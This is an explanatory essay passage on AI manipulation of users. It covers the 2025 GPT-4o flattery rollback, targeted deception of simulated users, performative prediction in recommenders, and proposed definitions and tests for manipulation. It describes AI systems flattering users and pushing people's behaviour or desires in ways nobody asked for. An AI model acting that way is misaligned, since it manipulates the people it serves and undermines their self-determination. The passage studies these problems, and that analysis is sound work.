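The users were again simulated, and real people may withdraw their approval when they discover that the booking never happened. But there is some evidence from a real product. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o that had made the model excessively flattering. The company said that several changes had together caused this, including a new training signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. The model flattered users in general, which is different from the targeting that Williams and colleagues found.

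### Forecasts that change what they forecast

In 2020, Juan Perdomo and colleagues introduced the term performative prediction for cases where acting on a forecast changes what it forecasts. Suppose a video site predicts the probability p that the researcher with the harsh reviews will watch a video this afternoon, and displays its invitation more prominently when p is higher. Without any invitation, the researcher would watch on 30 per cent of afternoons. With it, the probability is:

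q = 0.3 + 0.5p

The site's first forecast, based on old records, is 0.3. Acting on it raises the true probability to 0.45. The site retrains its model on the new data and forecasts 0.45, which raises the probability to 0.525. With further retraining, both the forecast and the probability approach 0.6. Perdomo and colleagues call such a point performatively stable. They proved that repeated retraining converges to one if people's behaviour responds weakly enough to the forecast and the measure of error is smooth and strongly convex.

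At 0.6, the forecasts are perfectly calibrated against the log, even though the site has doubled the researcher's viewing. Calibration therefore can't show whether a site has discovered a habit or created it.

A stable forecast also does not necessarily have the smallest error. The expected Brier score in this example is q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = 0.3 − 0.1p. It is 0.24 at the stable point but only 0.20 if the site forecasts a video with certainty, even though the researcher then watches on just 80 per cent of afternoons. The certain forecast is overconfident, but it makes the researcher's behaviour more regular and so easier to forecast. A system that searched for the forecast with the lowest error would therefore push the researcher towards videos as hard as it could, even though nobody had asked it to promote them.

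A forecast can also fail because the person it concerns learns of it. The philosopher Michael Scriven argued in 1965 that some human behaviour is essentially unpredictable, because a person who wants to prove a forecaster wrong can find out the forecast and do the opposite. For example, a walker who is told he will turn left can turn right. Keeping the forecast secret does not fully answer Scriven's argument, because he supposed that the walker might have the same information and computing power as the forecaster and so could work out the forecast alone. David Lewis and Jane Richardson replied in 1966 that the forecaster and the walker cannot both have enough time to finish their calculations, because each calculation would have to include the other.

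A published forecast can come true even when people tend to defy it. Herbert Simon showed in 1954 that if the share of people who act a certain way varies smoothly with the published forecast, at least one forecast will come true when published. For example, if walkers who hear that they will turn left with probability p do so with probability 1 − p, the correct forecast is 0.5, which doesn't help anyone predict which way a particular walker will turn.

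Scriven's argument gives people a possible defence, since someone who sees how a site expects them to behave can decide to behave differently. This defence works only for people who want to resist. Others may accept the forecast as a description of themselves and behave as it predicts, much as one of Tempo's participants considered adopting its description of them.

### Tests for manipulation

Not all influence is manipulation. Few people would object to a sign that influences walkers by truthfully announcing a discount. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll et al., 2023) identifies four features that definitions of manipulation draw on, which are whether the system has an incentive to influence the person, acts with intent, does so covertly, and harms them. The program that won the choice-engineering competition was covert and had an incentive, but it barely harmed anyone.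 The recommender in the scandal example has an incentive, but it is unclear what intent would mean for it. A test that requires all four features could therefore miss both cases.

One proposal, from a second summary of George and colleagues' work, is to fit a small network to each user's logged behaviour and flag anyone whose response to unrewarded choices drifts outside the normal range. This needs no theory of what the person wants. But people's habits also drift when they learn something or change jobs, and if a platform has been steering all its users for years, the normal range will include the effects of that steering.

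In their simulations, Carroll and colleagues compared how people changed with the system to how they would have changed without it. This comparison is also difficult to rely on, because nobody knows how someone who has used recommenders since childhood would have changed without them. That change might not have been benign either, since people can acquire bad habits on their own.

Researchers could also explain the influence to the people affected and ask whether they mind. This respects their judgement, but it may fail in the worst cases, because a system that has changed what someone wants may also have changed what they object to. Asking beforehand avoids that problem, but most people would then veto changes they might later be glad of.

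Armstrong and Mindermann propose a test based on regret. A system overrides a person's preferences if its action puts them in a situation where they get much less reward, by their own reward function, than they could have. This test distinguishes a manipulative advertisement from an informative one even when both produce the same number of sales, because only the manipulative one leads people to buy things that are bad for them by their own standards.

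The test requires knowing the person's reward function, which their behaviour does not determine. Suppose an advertisement makes someone buy a watch they would never otherwise have considered. The advertisement may have overridden their preferences, or they may have always wanted watches after seeing advertisements like that one and acted perfectly rationally. Both explanations predict the same purchases in every situation.

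This definition also provides no neutral starting point. If a system could have made someone perfectly rational but left them as they were, it has overridden their preferences, because they will do worse than they might have. A system built to minimise regret would therefore have a reason to take control of anyone who makes mistakes.

A system that maximises expected reward under uncertainty may induce new desires even in a person who makes no mistakes. Suppose the system is 99 per cent sure of someone's true preferences, and leaving them alone is worth 10. It could instead induce them to pursue some easily satisfied desire, which would be worth 9.9 by those preferences. It gives a 1 per cent probability to the theory that, once induced, this desire is what they really want, in which case satisfying it would be worth 40. Inducing the desire then has an expected value of 0.01 × 40 + 0.99 ×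 9.9, or about 10.2, which is more than 10, so the system induces it. It can also search for the desire with the highest expected value. Ruling out such theories requires an assumption about which changes to a person are legitimate, and Armstrong and Mindermann acknowledge that their definition does not yet capture ideas such as mental integrity or self-determination.
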